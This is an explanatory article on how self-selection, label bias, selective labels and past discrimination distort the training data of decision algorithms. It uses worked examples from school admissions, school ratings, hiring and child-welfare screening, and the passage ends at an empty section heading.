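# Self-Selection and Past Discrimination as Sources of Bias in the Training Data of Decision Algorithms

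## What do the data behind a decision algorithm record?

A decision algorithm computes a score from a person's recorded characteristics and bases a decision about them on it. Courts use such algorithms to assess defendants awaiting trial, hospitals use them to flag patients at risk of sepsis, and employment services use them to sort jobseekers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60 per cent of the US population lived in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools in pre-trial decisions.

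Developers usually build decision algorithms from records of what an institution knew about people in earlier cases and how those cases turned out. The people in these records chose their own schools and occupations, whereas a researcher running an experiment would have assigned them at random. They often chose for reasons that also affect how well they do, which economists call self-selection. Earlier officials, some of them unfair, also decided whom to admit, hire or release. Centorrino, Florens and Loubes (2022), in *Fairness constraint in Structural Econometrics and Application to fair estimation*, illustrate both problems with the example of a university admissions office.

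### The score and the decision

The university wants to admit applicants who will do well in a test. It has the test results of previous applicants, and those from private high schools scored higher than those from public ones. Let Y stand for the test result, S for the type of school (1 for private, 0 for public) and Z for the other inputs, such as grades and family income. S is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic whose influence on the score the university wants to limit. The learning model is

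Y = f(Z, S) + U,

where f(Z, S) is the score and U collects whatever else affects the result.

Using S in this model raises two concerns. If private schooling raises the score, private-school pupils score higher than public-school pupils with the same grades and income. Families also chose the school for reasons that the application form does not record.

The decision rule is separate from the score. The university might admit everyone whose score reaches some cut-off, which it sets according to how bad each kind of mistake is. For a pass-or-fail outcome, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) show in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that the best cut-off is a predicted probability of one half when wrongly admitting and wrongly rejecting an applicant are equally bad. If wrongly admitting is worse, the cut-off should rise, but the score stays the same.

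A fair score does not guarantee a fair decision, so the distinction between them matters. Suppose three private-school applicants have scores of 50, 60 and 70, and three public-school applicants all have 60. The averages are equal, but a cut-off of 65 admits one private-school applicant and nobody from a public school. Admission rates would be equal at every common cut-off only if the two groups had the same distribution of scores. Centorrino and colleagues nevertheless constrain the score because, they explain, decision rules are often nonlinear, which makes estimation much harder.

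### What varies together and what would change

Regression estimates the conditional average E[Y | Z, S], which is the mean outcome among people with the same inputs. If past private-school applicants with a grade average of 80 had a mean test score of 70, the prediction for the next such applicant is 70. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) shows that no function of the inputs has a smaller mean squared error than the conditional average. Machine-learning methods that minimise squared error estimate the same average, and they are useful when there are too many combinations of inputs to calculate each average separately.

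A conditional average describes how variables are related, but it does not necessarily show the effect of moving a pupil from a public to a private school. Economists define this effect using potential outcomes. Each pupil has two, Y(1) after private schooling and Y(0) after public schooling, and the data include only one of them. If a girl would score 68 after private school and 65 after public school, private schooling would raise her score by three points, but if she went to public school, the university's data include only the 65.

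*Set-Valued Control Functions* (2024) defines the structural function as the one that gives the potential outcome when someone sets an input externally. In the admissions model, f is structural if f(Z, 1) − f(Z, 0) is the change that would result from moving a pupil with characteristics Z to a private school while U stays the same.

Confusingly, the equation Y = f(Z, S) + U looks identical whether f is a regression or a structural function. What differs is U. In a regression U is just the leftover, and it averages zero at every combination of inputs by construction. In a structural model U consists of real things such as ability, motivation and help at home, and there is no reason why these should average out to zero among the pupils of each type of school. Angrist, Hull and Walters (2022), in *Methods for Measuring School Effectiveness*, give the example of charter schools, publicly funded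 schools that families apply to: their pupils may be more motivated, or have more educated parents, than the typical urban pupil. School type is then endogenous, meaning that it is correlated with the unobserved factors that affect the outcome. Taking the conditional average of both sides of the structural equation gives

E[Y | Z, S] = f(Z, S) + E[U | Z, S].

A regression learns the left-hand side, which equals the structural function only if the last term is zero. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* illustrates the difference with an invented case in which smoking marijuana has no effect on lifespan, but people who smoke it also tend to drink. A regression would correctly predict earlier deaths among smokers, but a doctor who used it to advise patients would wrongly expect them to live longer if they quit.

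An instrument, W, is a way around endogeneity. It is a variable that shifts the endogenous input but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The standard example in Angrist and colleagues is a school with more applicants than places that offers its places by lottery. Let W = 1 for winners, and let S now mean attendance at that school. Chance decides who wins, so winners and losers have the same ability on average. Two more things must hold: the offer has to raise attendance, and it must affect results only through attendance. If the school adds the same number of points for everyone, that number is

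(E[Y | W = 1] − E[Y | W = 0]) / (E[S | W = 1] − E[S | W = 0]).

If winners score three points more than losers on average and are 60 percentage points more likely to attend, the effect of attending is 3 / 0.6, or five points. The division is necessary because some winners decline the offer and some losers get in another way.

When the effect differs from pupil to pupil, the ratio is, under a few further assumptions, the average effect only among people whose behaviour the instrument changed. Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens showed this in the 1990s, and the Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) explains it for general readers. A lottery therefore reveals little about pupils who would have attended anyway or families who never applied.

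### Three definitions of a fair score

Statistical parity requires the average score to be the same in every group, so E[f(Z, S) | S = s] = E[f(Z, S)] for every s. Irrelevance in prediction requires the score to stay the same when only the sensitive attribute changes. With two types of school, this means f(z, 1) = f(z, 0) for every z. With a continuous attribute, the derivative of f with respect to that attribute must be zero. Centorrino and colleagues use both definitions.

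Irrelevance in prediction and statistical parity can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose the score is the applicant's school grade, and private-school applicants average 80 while public-school applicants average 70. Irrelevance in prediction holds because applicants with the same grade get the same score, but statistical parity fails because the average scores differ by ten points. The university could restore parity by adding ten points to every public-school applicant's score. But then a private-school applicant and a public-school applicant who both have a grade of 75 would score 75 and 85, which violates irrelevance in prediction.

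*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalised odds, which requires predictions to be independent of group membership among people with the same outcome. If the test is pass-or-fail, the university must admit the same share of each group among applicants who would pass, and likewise among those who would fail. Ideally the outcome is the true one, Y*, but developers usually have only the recorded Y, and a predictor that satisfies equalised odds for Y can violate it for Y*. Centorrino and colleagues connect irrelevance in prediction with "equality of odds" for people who share the same characteristics Z, which is a different condition from equalised odds.

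Equalised odds can also conflict with statistical parity. Suppose a university admits a share t of the applicants who would pass and a share q of those who would fail. Equalised odds requires t and q to be the same in every group. If a proportion p of a group would pass, the university admits a share q + (t − q)p of that group. Two groups with different values of p can therefore have the same admission rate only if t = q, which means that admission is unrelated to whether an applicant would pass. Barocas and colleagues prove the general result for outcomes with two values. The result does not extend to outcomes with more than two values, so a university that predicts a graded test result might be able to satisfy both criteria.

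School type is an unusual sensitive attribute because it is not among the legally protected categories that Barocas and colleagues list for the United States, which include race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth. But it can act as a proxy for race. Angrist and colleagues compared 6,038 applicants to nine urban charter schools in Massachusetts with the wider population of the state's urban school districts. The applicants were more likely to be Black and less likely to be classified as English language learners. A model that uses this kind of school choice as an input therefore receives some information about race even if race is not in the dataset.

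Deleting school type from the inputs also does little to solve the problem, because many inputs that are each weakly related to group membership can together predict it accurately. Centorrino and colleagues warn that both of their definitions may fail to deliver fairness when Z and S are strongly correlated. For example, a score can satisfy irrelevance in prediction by ignoring school type, yet still favour private-school pupils through income if they come from richer families and income raises the score.

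### How choices and past decisions reach the data

Self-selection and past discrimination first affect the data through the inputs. Whether an application form lists a child's school as private or public partly reflects her family's choice. It can also reflect a selective school's decision to reject her, and weaker teaching at the school she attended instead may have lowered her grades. Hiring data contain the same mixture of people's own choices and other people's decisions. Centorrino and colleagues note that men and women sort themselves into different occupations because of past or present preferences or cultural customs. A model trained on the resulting records can learn that gender matters for the job.

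Bias can also enter through the label, the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. Label bias is a systematic difference, varying by group, between that quantity and the one the institution cares about. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give two common cases, arrests as a measure of crime and medical spending as a measure of medical need. If two people offend equally often, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood will be arrested more often. In the university example, suppose the test includes an essay, and graders give essays by private-school applicants three points too many. A regression on the marks will then overstate the gap between otherwise similar private-school and public-school applicants by three points, and collecting more marks from the same graders will not correct this. Barocas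 and colleagues point out that automated essay graders learn from human marks, and that human graders are sometimes prejudiced by linguistic signs of social group.

Systematic bias does more harm than careless marking that affects both groups equally, because careless errors tend to average out. Systematic bias is also hard to find. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label biases "fundamentally unobservable" from purely observational data, since biased labels and real differences between groups can produce the same records.

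In the extreme case, the label is the past decision itself, D, where D = 1 for people the institution accepted. A model trained on D learns to imitate the old admissions officers. According to *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), training on D can lead to the familiar result that biased data produce a biased algorithm, but training on the later outcomes of the people who were selected need not.

Training on later outcomes also has a problem, which researchers call selective labels: past decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes an example from D'Amour's time as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. If the model would have refused a loan that the human officers had granted, he could look up whether the borrower repaid, but if the model would have granted a loan that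 the officers had refused, there was no repayment record to check.

The admissions example avoids this as long as every applicant sits the test. If the university predicts first-year grades instead, only admitted students have a label, and the model learns E[Y | Z, S, D = 1]. That would be harmless if the officers had relied only on Z and S and had admitted some applicants with every kind of record. But they may also have relied on interviews that the data don't record. An applicant with weak grades who got in probably impressed an interviewer, so her good first year is poor evidence of how rejected applicants with equally weak grades would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats such unrecorded information as a central obstacle to judging whether an algorithm would improve on human decisions.

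Self-selection also affects the data, because people who never applied are missing from it. Acceptance lets us observe a person's outcome, but it can also change that outcome. For example, an admitted student who receives extra tutoring may do well partly because of the tutoring. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) therefore models past decisions as a cause of both the true outcome and its recorded proxy.

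Several of these routes can affect a single row of the data. For example, a private school might turn a girl away because of her background, a grader might then mark down her essay, and the university might reject her. Her row would show a public-school applicant with a low test score and no first-year grade. An applicant whose parents preferred the local school, and who wrote a weaker essay, could have the same row.

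## How does choosing one's own school distort what a model learns?

The university knows which type of school each applicant attended, but not how much help she had at home. Suppose every test score follows the rule

Y = 50 + 4S + 10H,

where S is again 1 for a private-school pupil, and H is 1 for a pupil whose family strongly supports her studies. No application form records H, so it belongs to U. Suppose also that 80 per cent of private-school pupils and 30 per cent of public-school pupils have strong support.

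Private-school pupils then average 50 + 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 62 points, and public-school pupils average 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 53. A model trained on these records learns a gap of 9 points. But moving a pupil from a public to a private school would raise her score by only 4. The other 5 points come from selection, since pupils with strong support at home are more likely to be in private schools.

### The omitted-variable formula

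The same calculation works for any rule of the form Y = a + bS + cH. Let p₁ be the share of private-school pupils with strong support, and p₀ the share of public-school pupils. The two groups average a + b + cp₁ and a + cp₀, so the gap between them is

E[Y | S = 1] − E[Y | S = 0] = b + c(p₁ − p₀).

Economists call this the omitted-variable formula. The first term is the school's effect and the second is the bias from leaving out H. The bias is zero if support makes no difference to scores (c = 0) or if support is equally common in both types of school (p₁ = p₀). Collecting more records does not reduce the bias; a million applicants would only give the university a more precise estimate of 9.

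Recording other inputs can help. Suppose the application form includes family income, and that 90 per cent of richer pupils in private schools and 70 per cent of those in public schools have strong support, compared with 40 and 20 per cent of poorer pupils. (These figures match the earlier ones if 80 per cent of private-school pupils and 20 per cent of public-school pupils come from richer families.) At each level of income, strong support is only 20 percentage points more common in private schools, so the model learns a school gap of 4 + 10 × 0.2 = 6 points instead of 9.

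However, the model also learns that richer pupils score 5 points more than poorer pupils at the same type of school, even though income has no effect on scores in this example. Some of the bias has moved from the sensitive attribute to income, which the university may regard as a harmless input. In a linear regression with several other inputs Z, the formula still holds if we replace p₁ − p₀ with the coefficient on S from a regression of H on S and Z.

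Selection can also make private schooling look worse than it is. Suppose that parents who have no time to help with homework tend to pay for a private school instead, so that only 20 per cent of private-school pupils have strong support, compared with 90 per cent of public-school pupils. Private-school pupils then average 56 points and public-school pupils 59. The model learns a gap of −3 points, which is the 4-point benefit of private schooling minus the 7 points lost through weaker support, so private schooling appears to lower scores although it raises them. In this example, the gap is negative whenever the share of pupils with strong support is more than 40 percentage points higher in public schools.

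### School ratings in New York and Denver

Ratings of American schools have the same problem. State agencies and websites rate schools by their pupils' test results, and families use the ratings to decide where to live and which schools to apply to. In large urban districts, schools with more White pupils tend to have higher ratings. These schools might teach better, or they might enrol pupils who would do well anywhere.

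Angrist, Hull and colleagues (2024), in *Race and the Mismeasure of School Quality*, separated the two explanations by comparing two kinds of ratings for middle schools in New York City and Denver. A levels rating is the share of pupils whom state tests classify as proficient, and a progress rating is based on how much pupils' results improve from year to year. In New York, a school with ten percentage points more White pupils had a levels rating about 0.35 standard deviations higher and a progress rating about 0.11 standard deviations higher.

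Their instrument comes from how both districts assign places. Families rank the schools they want, up to five in Denver and up to twelve programmes in New York. Schools give priority to some applicants, such as siblings of current pupils, and a central algorithm matches pupils to schools. A lottery number usually breaks ties. Some selective New York schools use earlier grades and test scores instead, and for these the researchers relied on applicants close to the cut-off.

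Families who rank popular schools first differ from those who do not, so offers alone are not random. The researchers therefore calculated each applicant's probability of getting an offer from each school, given the applicant's preferences and priorities. Among applicants with the same probability, chance determines who gets the offer. About a quarter of pupils had a probability between zero and one for at least one school.

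The researchers used earlier test scores to check whether this worked. In New York, pupils with offers from higher-rated schools had much higher maths scores before they started. Once the researchers controlled for the probability of an offer, the difference almost vanished.

Some schools had room for every applicant, so there was no lottery from which to estimate their individual effects. The researchers instead estimated how a school's effect varies with its characteristics, including its ratings and its share of White pupils. They used the random part of the offers to predict the characteristics of the school each pupil attended, then related those predictions to the pupil's later test scores.

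This assumes that each school adds the same amount to every pupil's score, and that any differences in quality that the characteristics do not capture average out across offers. In earlier work in both cities, the researchers found little sign that school effects vary from pupil to pupil, which supports the first assumption.

In the results table, the slope is the difference in rating, or in estimated school effect, between a hypothetical school with only White pupils and one with none. Accuracy is the share of the variation in true school effects that a rating predicts.

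| Measure | Slope, New York | Slope, Denver | Accuracy, New York | Accuracy, Denver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels rating | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Progress rating | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Progress rating adjusted for White share | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Estimated school effect | 0.00 | 0.19 | – | – |

In New York, the share of White pupils has essentially no relationship with how much a school improves test scores, so selection explains almost the whole gap in the earlier example. The Denver estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it is less precise and cannot rule out a moderate relationship.

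Angrist and colleagues propose a simple adjustment. They regress the progress rating on the share of White pupils and subtract the part of each school's rating that the regression predicts. Suppose two New York schools have the same progress rating, but 60 per cent of pupils are White at the first and 10 per cent at the second. The adjustment lowers the first school's rating by 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11 relative to the second, or about half a standard deviation.

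The adjusted rating is unrelated to White enrolment and slightly more accurate than the original. Removing information improved accuracy because, among New York schools with the same progress rating, those with more White pupils improved scores by less, so the original rating was too generous to them. If schools with more White pupils had been much better at teaching, the same adjustment would have made the rating less accurate. The method therefore first requires an estimate like the one from the lotteries.

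The results also apply only to comparisons within a district. Nationally, levels ratings are also more strongly related to White enrolment than progress ratings are, and the researchers conjecture that this reflects selection elsewhere.

### Private schooling without a lottery

Private schools rarely admit pupils by lottery, so researchers need other ways to separate the school's effect from selection. In *Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables*, Altonji, Elder and Taber (2005) studied Catholic high schools in the United States using a survey that followed pupils who were in eighth grade in 1988. Of the Catholic high school pupils, 98 per cent graduated and 59 per cent were at a four-year college in 1994, compared with 85 and 31 per cent of public-school pupils. The Catholic high school pupils also scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on twelfth-grade tests.

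Earlier studies had used a family's religion or its distance from a Catholic school as an instrument. Altonji, Elder and Taber concluded in *An Evaluation of Instrumental Variable Strategies* that neither was useful in the available data. In the 1988 survey, Catholic high school pupils lived much closer to a Catholic school on average than public-school pupils did, but they were also much less likely to live in rural areas (3 per cent, compared with 36 per cent). Distance therefore seems doubtful as an instrument, because living in a city could affect a pupil's chances of going to college in many other ways.

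The 2005 study therefore concentrated on pupils who had attended Catholic schools in eighth grade, some of whom then moved to public high schools. The pupils who moved and those who stayed were more alike to begin with. After the researchers controlled for family background, earlier test scores and behaviour, the Catholic high school pupils were still about 9 percentage points more likely to graduate and 15 points more likely to be at college. Their advantage in maths was only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

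Unrecorded differences might still explain these gaps. To judge how large those differences would have to be, Altonji and colleagues combined the recorded characteristics into an index that predicts graduation, and calculated how much higher the index was for pupils at Catholic high schools, relative to its variance. They then estimated how much bias would result if the unrecorded characteristics differed to the same degree.

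If selection on unrecorded characteristics were as strong as selection on recorded ones, it would produce an apparent effect on graduation of 0.29 on the scale of the statistical model. The estimated effect was 1.03, so selection on unrecorded characteristics would have to be about 3.55 times as strong as selection on recorded ones (1.03 / 0.29) to explain all of it. The ratio was 1.43 for college attendance and 1.04 for maths scores.

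The researchers argue that the true ratio is probably below one, because surveys tend to collect characteristics already known to be important, and because events during high school can affect whether a pupil graduates but not which school she chose beforehand. If the two kinds of selection were equally strong, the effect on graduation would fall to about 5 percentage points and the effect on college attendance to 2 or 3, neither clearly different from zero in their main model. They conclude that Catholic schools substantially raise graduation rates and, more tentatively, college attendance, but probably do little for test scores.

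The argument about the ratio is plausible, but it is a judgement about factors nobody recorded. If it is right, self-selection distorts some labels much more than others. A model that predicts test scores from Catholic schooling would learn mostly selection, while one that predicts graduation would also learn a real effect of the schooling.

English data show a similar difficulty. FFT Education Datalab's *Long term outcomes* (2019) found that the gap in later outcomes between private-school and state-school pupils was much narrower among pupils with similar earlier results and basic characteristics. The analysis could not determine whether the remaining gap came from the schools or from the families' resources.

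### Students with equal grades at university

A university that uses school type to predict performance usually knows applicants' grades as well. In England, taking grades into account reverses the private-school gap. Among 2013–14 graduates, 82 per cent of those from private schools and 73 per cent of those from state schools got one of the top two classes of degree. But state-school students were 4 percentage points ahead in a statistical model that held entry grades and other characteristics constant.

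Both results come from HEFCE, which then funded English universities. HEFCE first published the 82 and 73 per cent figures the wrong way round, and several newspapers reported that state-school students did better overall. Smithers (2015) describes in *HEFCE's Blunder* how his research centre noticed the mistake.

The error did not affect the comparisons at each grade. HEFCE's *Differences in degree outcomes* (2015) gives results by grades at A-level, the exams most English applicants take at 18. Among students with two As and a B, 90 per cent from state schools and 86 per cent from private schools got a degree in one of the top two classes. Among those with two Bs and a C, the figures were 80 and 72 per cent. There was almost no difference among students with straight As.

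Smithers objects that the 4-point advantage describes how state-school students would do if they had the same entry qualifications as private-school students. In fact, about a third of private-school graduates had entered with straight As, compared with a tenth of those from state schools. He is right that the figure does not describe the two groups as they are. But a university comparing two applicants with the same grades needs to know about differences at equal grades, which his objection leaves unchanged.

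An invented example shows how the private-school coefficient can change sign when a model controls for school grades, even if private schools help their pupils. Suppose a pupil's school grade and later university mark both equal her ability, except that private schooling adds 5 points to the grade and 2 points to the mark. If a private-school student and a state-school student both have a grade of 75, their abilities are 70 and 75, and their university marks will be 72 and 75. If private-school students also have 4 points more ability on average, their university marks will still be 6 points higher on average. In the omitted-variable formula, the coefficient at equal grades is 2 − 5 = −3, because private-school students have 5 points less ability than state-school students with the same grade.

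The pattern also appears in earlier English data. HEFCE's *Differences in degree outcomes* (2014) followed about 132,000 students who entered university in 2007–08 and compared those with equal results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. Among students with the equivalent of eight As, 73 per cent of those from state schools and 69 per cent of those from private schools got a degree in one of the top two classes. Among those with eight Bs, the figures were 52 and 43 per cent. Researchers at Cambridge Assessment found a difference in the same direction inside and outside the Russell Group, an association of prestigious British universities. In Australia, according to The Conversation's *State school kids do better at uni*, state-school students matched the first-year marks of private-school students whose entrance scores were three to six points higher.

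In *Awarding gaps in higher education by ethnicity, schooling and family background*, Boero, Karanja and colleagues (2022) discuss several explanations for the gap. One is the mechanism in the example, that private schools raise grades more than they raise later performance. Another is that private-school students have less reason to work hard at university because they already have good job prospects. If so, the gap should be largest at the most prestigious universities, yet earlier research found no clear gap at Oxford and Cambridge. Private schools might also teach in a way that suits exams better than university study.

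Private schools may also help pupils get onto courses for which their grades are relatively weak. Blanden, Cassagneau-Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Private Highs*, studied 184,070 English students who entered university in 2019. They ranked students by their exam results and courses by the results of their typical student. Lower-achieving students from private schools enrolled on courses about 15 percentiles higher than state-school students with similar results. Among the highest achievers, the difference was about 5 percentiles. Most of the gap arose because private-school pupils applied to more competitive courses, even as their safer options.

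Students on more demanding courses might get worse degrees, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 2014, HEFCE allowed for differences between universities and still found that state-school students did better than private-school students with the same grades.

The relationship between school type and degree results also varies between ethnic groups. Boero and colleagues analysed 12,815 British students who graduated from one university between 2013–14 and 2018–19. With controls for entry grades, sex and family background, White students from private schools were 6 percentage points less likely to get a first-class degree than White students from state schools. Black and mixed-ethnicity students from private schools were 6 points more likely to get one than those from state schools, though this estimate is fairly uncertain because it is based on about 1,000 students. Among Asian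 students, there was no difference on average. Because most students at this university are White, a model with a single coefficient for school type would learn roughly the pattern for White students and apply it to everyone.

All these degree results are selective labels, so they do not necessarily apply to applicants whom universities rejected.

### Men and women in different occupations

The omitted-variable formula also applies to the hiring example of Centorrino and colleagues, in which men and women sort themselves into different occupations. Suppose experience in a field adds 10 points to a worker's performance rating and gender has no effect. If 60 per cent of male applicants and 20 per cent of female applicants have this experience, but the employer does not record it, a model will predict ratings 4 points higher for men.

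Unlike in the school example, where pupils or their parents choose the sensitive attribute itself, people here self-select into an occupation and do not choose their gender in order to get a job. Recording experience would remove the false gap in this example.

But recording people's occupations can also create a false gap. Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women are very keen on engineering, and another 20% of each are fairly keen. Very keen engineers perform 10 points better than fairly keen ones. If custom keeps the fairly keen women out of engineering but not the fairly keen men, all the female engineers will be very keen, compared with half of the male engineers. A model trained on engineers' records will learn that women perform 5 points better, although gender has no effect on how well anyone does the job.

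## How do past unfair decisions enter the data, and do they always reappear in predictions?

In the engineering example, custom kept fairly keen women out of the profession and only the keenest entered, so the model learned that women were better engineers. If a manager had unfairly refused to hire the fairly keen women, the records would have been the same. Past discrimination can therefore raise a model's predictions for the group it harmed, although it can also lower them.

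The direction of the bias depends on how the unfair decision enters the data. A developer may use the decision itself as the label. Unfair treatment may also have changed the inputs, such as grades and convictions, or determined whose outcomes were recorded.

### When the past decision is the label

In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places, and interviewed about a quarter of the applicants. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, had written a program to choose whom to interview, hoping to save work and make the choices more consistent. According to *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, he analysed how staff made their choices and modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95 per cent correlation with the selection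 panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was making all the initial selections.

The application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from surnames and places of birth. Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer, recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) that in November 1986 he asked an administrator who was using the program to enter one applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37. Low scores were better, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman.

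Collier directly tested whether sex and ethnicity affected the program's scores, but he changed both together, so the two scores do not show how much each mattered. The administrator told him that the program penalised applicants much more heavily for ethnicity than for sex. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race.

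The school had taken the program's agreement with the panel as evidence that it worked. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the program and the panel both assessed the applicants in 1979 and agreed in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. But comparing the program with the panel cannot reveal a bias they share. Sixty applicants are 3 per cent of 2,000, so a program that treated all 60 fairly would have agreed with the panel slightly less often and, by that measure, looked slightly worse.

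The make-up of the student body did not reveal the problem either. About 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster, another London medical school. Lowry and Macpherson point out that such percentages mean little without the share of applicants who had non-European backgrounds, which nobody could calculate because the form did not record ethnicity.

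The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin later used machine learning for a similar purpose. Its GRADE system estimated the probability that the admissions committee would admit each PhD applicant (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013). The label was D, the committee's past decision, and the inputs included grades, test scores, recommendation letters and previous universities. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. It used only 58 of 427 possible inputs.

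Past decisions also entered GRADE through its inputs. Applicants came from 714 different universities, too many for the model to learn a reliable weight for each. The designers therefore replaced each university's name with a number based on the committee's past odds of admitting its applicants. Suppose the committee had admitted 10 of 20 applicants from one university and, out of prejudice, only 2 of 20 equally good applicants from another. The odds are 1 to 1 for the first and 1 to 9 for the second, so the next applicant from the second university would start at a disadvantage however good her own record was.

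Faculty members still looked at every application, but GRADE reduced the number of full reviews per applicant by 71 per cent. Reviewers only quickly checked applicants with very high or very low scores. This saved a lot of time, but an applicant whom the model underrated might not get the full review that could have corrected the mistake. The designers told reviewers to pay particular attention to publications and awards, which the model could not take into account.

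The university told Texas Standard that the department stopped using GRADE in early 2020 because changes in data and software made it hard to maintain. In a December 2020 tweet, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the department gave the potential to encode bias as the reason. Neither statement shows that GRADE's scores were unfair. Higher Ed Dive notes that the system treated attendance at an "elite" university as predictive of admission. The committee might have had good or bad reasons for preferring those universities, and a model of past decisions learns the preference in either case.

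A modest bias in past decisions can have a large effect on new ones. Suppose an institution wrongly rejected a fifth of the deserving applicants from one group, regardless of their other characteristics, and made no other mistakes. An applicant from that group who has a probability P of being deserving was then accepted with probability 0.8P. A model trained on these decisions that can distinguish the groups will therefore give her a score of 0.8P instead of P. With a cut-off of one half, it will reject everyone in the group for whom P is between 0.5 and 0.625, although the institution had accepted four-fifths of the deserving applicants among them.

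Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested the effect of such errors on seven datasets. They changed some favourable labels in the disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones, trained a model on the result and tested it on unaltered data. They compared how often the model correctly identified people with the favourable outcome in each group.

In a dataset on incomes, the model was originally 8 percentage points better at recognising high earners among men than among women. The gap grew to 21 points when the researchers changed a fifth of the women's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and to 55 points when they changed all of them. But in a dataset on reoffending, the gap between white and Black defendants changed little, from 17 points to 21 and then to 15.

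The difference seems to come from proxies. The models did not use the sensitive attribute directly, but the other inputs in the income data identified sex almost perfectly. The inputs in the reoffending data identified race much less accurately, so the model could not apply the false labels only to Black defendants and lowered its predictions for both groups. Real officials rarely make mistakes at random, so the experiments are better evidence of this mechanism than of the size of the bias in any real system.

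### Two explanations for Amazon's hiring tool

Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club. Amazon had trained the tool on CVs it had received over ten years, mostly from men.

One explanation is that the tool copied earlier recruiters who discriminated against women. Another is that the recruiters judged applicants by a relevant skill that more of the men had and that the tool's inputs did not capture. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) lists past biases and omitted variables as separate reasons why predictions go wrong.

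Unfair hiring and a difference in skill can produce identical data. Suppose that 40 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women have the skill, and that recruiters hire all the skilled men but only half of the skilled women. They hire 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. Now suppose that 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women have the skill, and that recruiters hire everyone who has it. The hiring rates are the same. If the data do not include the skill, a model will learn in both cases that words associated with women predict rejection.

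Recording the skill would show which explanation is correct. If the recruiters were fair, a model with data on the skill would give skilled men and skilled women the same score. If they discriminated, it would give skilled women a score of 0.5 and skilled men a score of 1. Adding inputs can therefore solve the problem of an omitted skill, but to remove the recruiters' prejudice, the developer would need a different or corrected label.

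### When past treatment changes the inputs

A model can be trained on an accurate label and still use inputs that reflect unfair treatment. Suppose teachers at public schools mark their pupils 6 points too low, while the university's test measures ability correctly. A public-school pupil with a grade of 70 will score 76 on the test, and a private-school pupil with the same grade will score 70.

If school type is one of the inputs, the model will learn to add 6 points to the grades of public-school pupils, and the teachers' bias will not reappear in the predictions. If the university deletes school type, the model has to give both pupils the same score. If half of the pupils with that grade come from each type of school, the score will be 73, which is 3 points too low for the public-school pupil and 3 points too high for the other. Requiring irrelevance in prediction would have the same effect.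 The English universities described earlier face a similar choice when they compare state-school and private-school applicants with equal grades.

The correction works only because the test does not share the teachers' bias. If the examiners also took 6 points off every public-school pupil, both pupils in the example would have a recorded result of 70, and the model would learn no correction. Criminal records often have this problem, because heavier policing of a neighbourhood adds both to its residents' past convictions and to their new arrests, which are the usual label.

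An input can also mean different things for different groups, even when every entry is correct. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that measures job stability by the number of days worked in the past three years. Even an accurate count understates the job stability of women who took maternity leave.

In other cases, unfair treatment has changed the quality that the input measures. If a girl learned less because a better school unfairly rejected her, her low grades accurately measure what she knows now, and a model that predicts a low test result may be right. Better measurement would not remove this effect of past discrimination, so the university has to decide whether to allow for it.

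Government records also contain more information about people who use public services than about people who don't. In the United States, agencies can often see the medical treatment of people with public insurance, but not that of people with private insurance. A critic of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate, argued that this difference leads to unfair scrutiny of low-income families. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies the problem mathematically, focusing on the case in which a missing record looks just like a true zero.

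Suppose, for example, that half of all families have public insurance and half have private insurance, and that 40 per cent of each group have received a certain treatment. A family's risk is 20 points if it has received the treatment and 10 points otherwise, so both groups average 14 points. The agency has records of every treatment under public insurance but none under private insurance.

Families with a recorded treatment all have a risk of 20. Families without one consist of untreated families with public insurance and all families with private insurance, and their average risk is 12.5. A model trained on these records will give publicly insured families an average score of 15.5 and privately insured families 12.5. If the agency investigates the fifth of families with the highest scores, all of them will have public insurance.

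Using the true effect of treatment would widen the gap in average scores from 3 points to 4. The model estimates that families with and without a recorded treatment differ in risk by 7.5 points, but the true effect of treatment on the score is 10 points. If the agency used the true figures, the average scores would be 14 and 10. Akpinar and colleagues also found in experiments that using the true parameters can make the outcome less fair, because the records of new families are incomplete in the same way as the old ones. In theory, incomplete records can also reduce disparities between groups, but in the real data they examined, the disparities usually grew.

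### When only accepted people have outcomes

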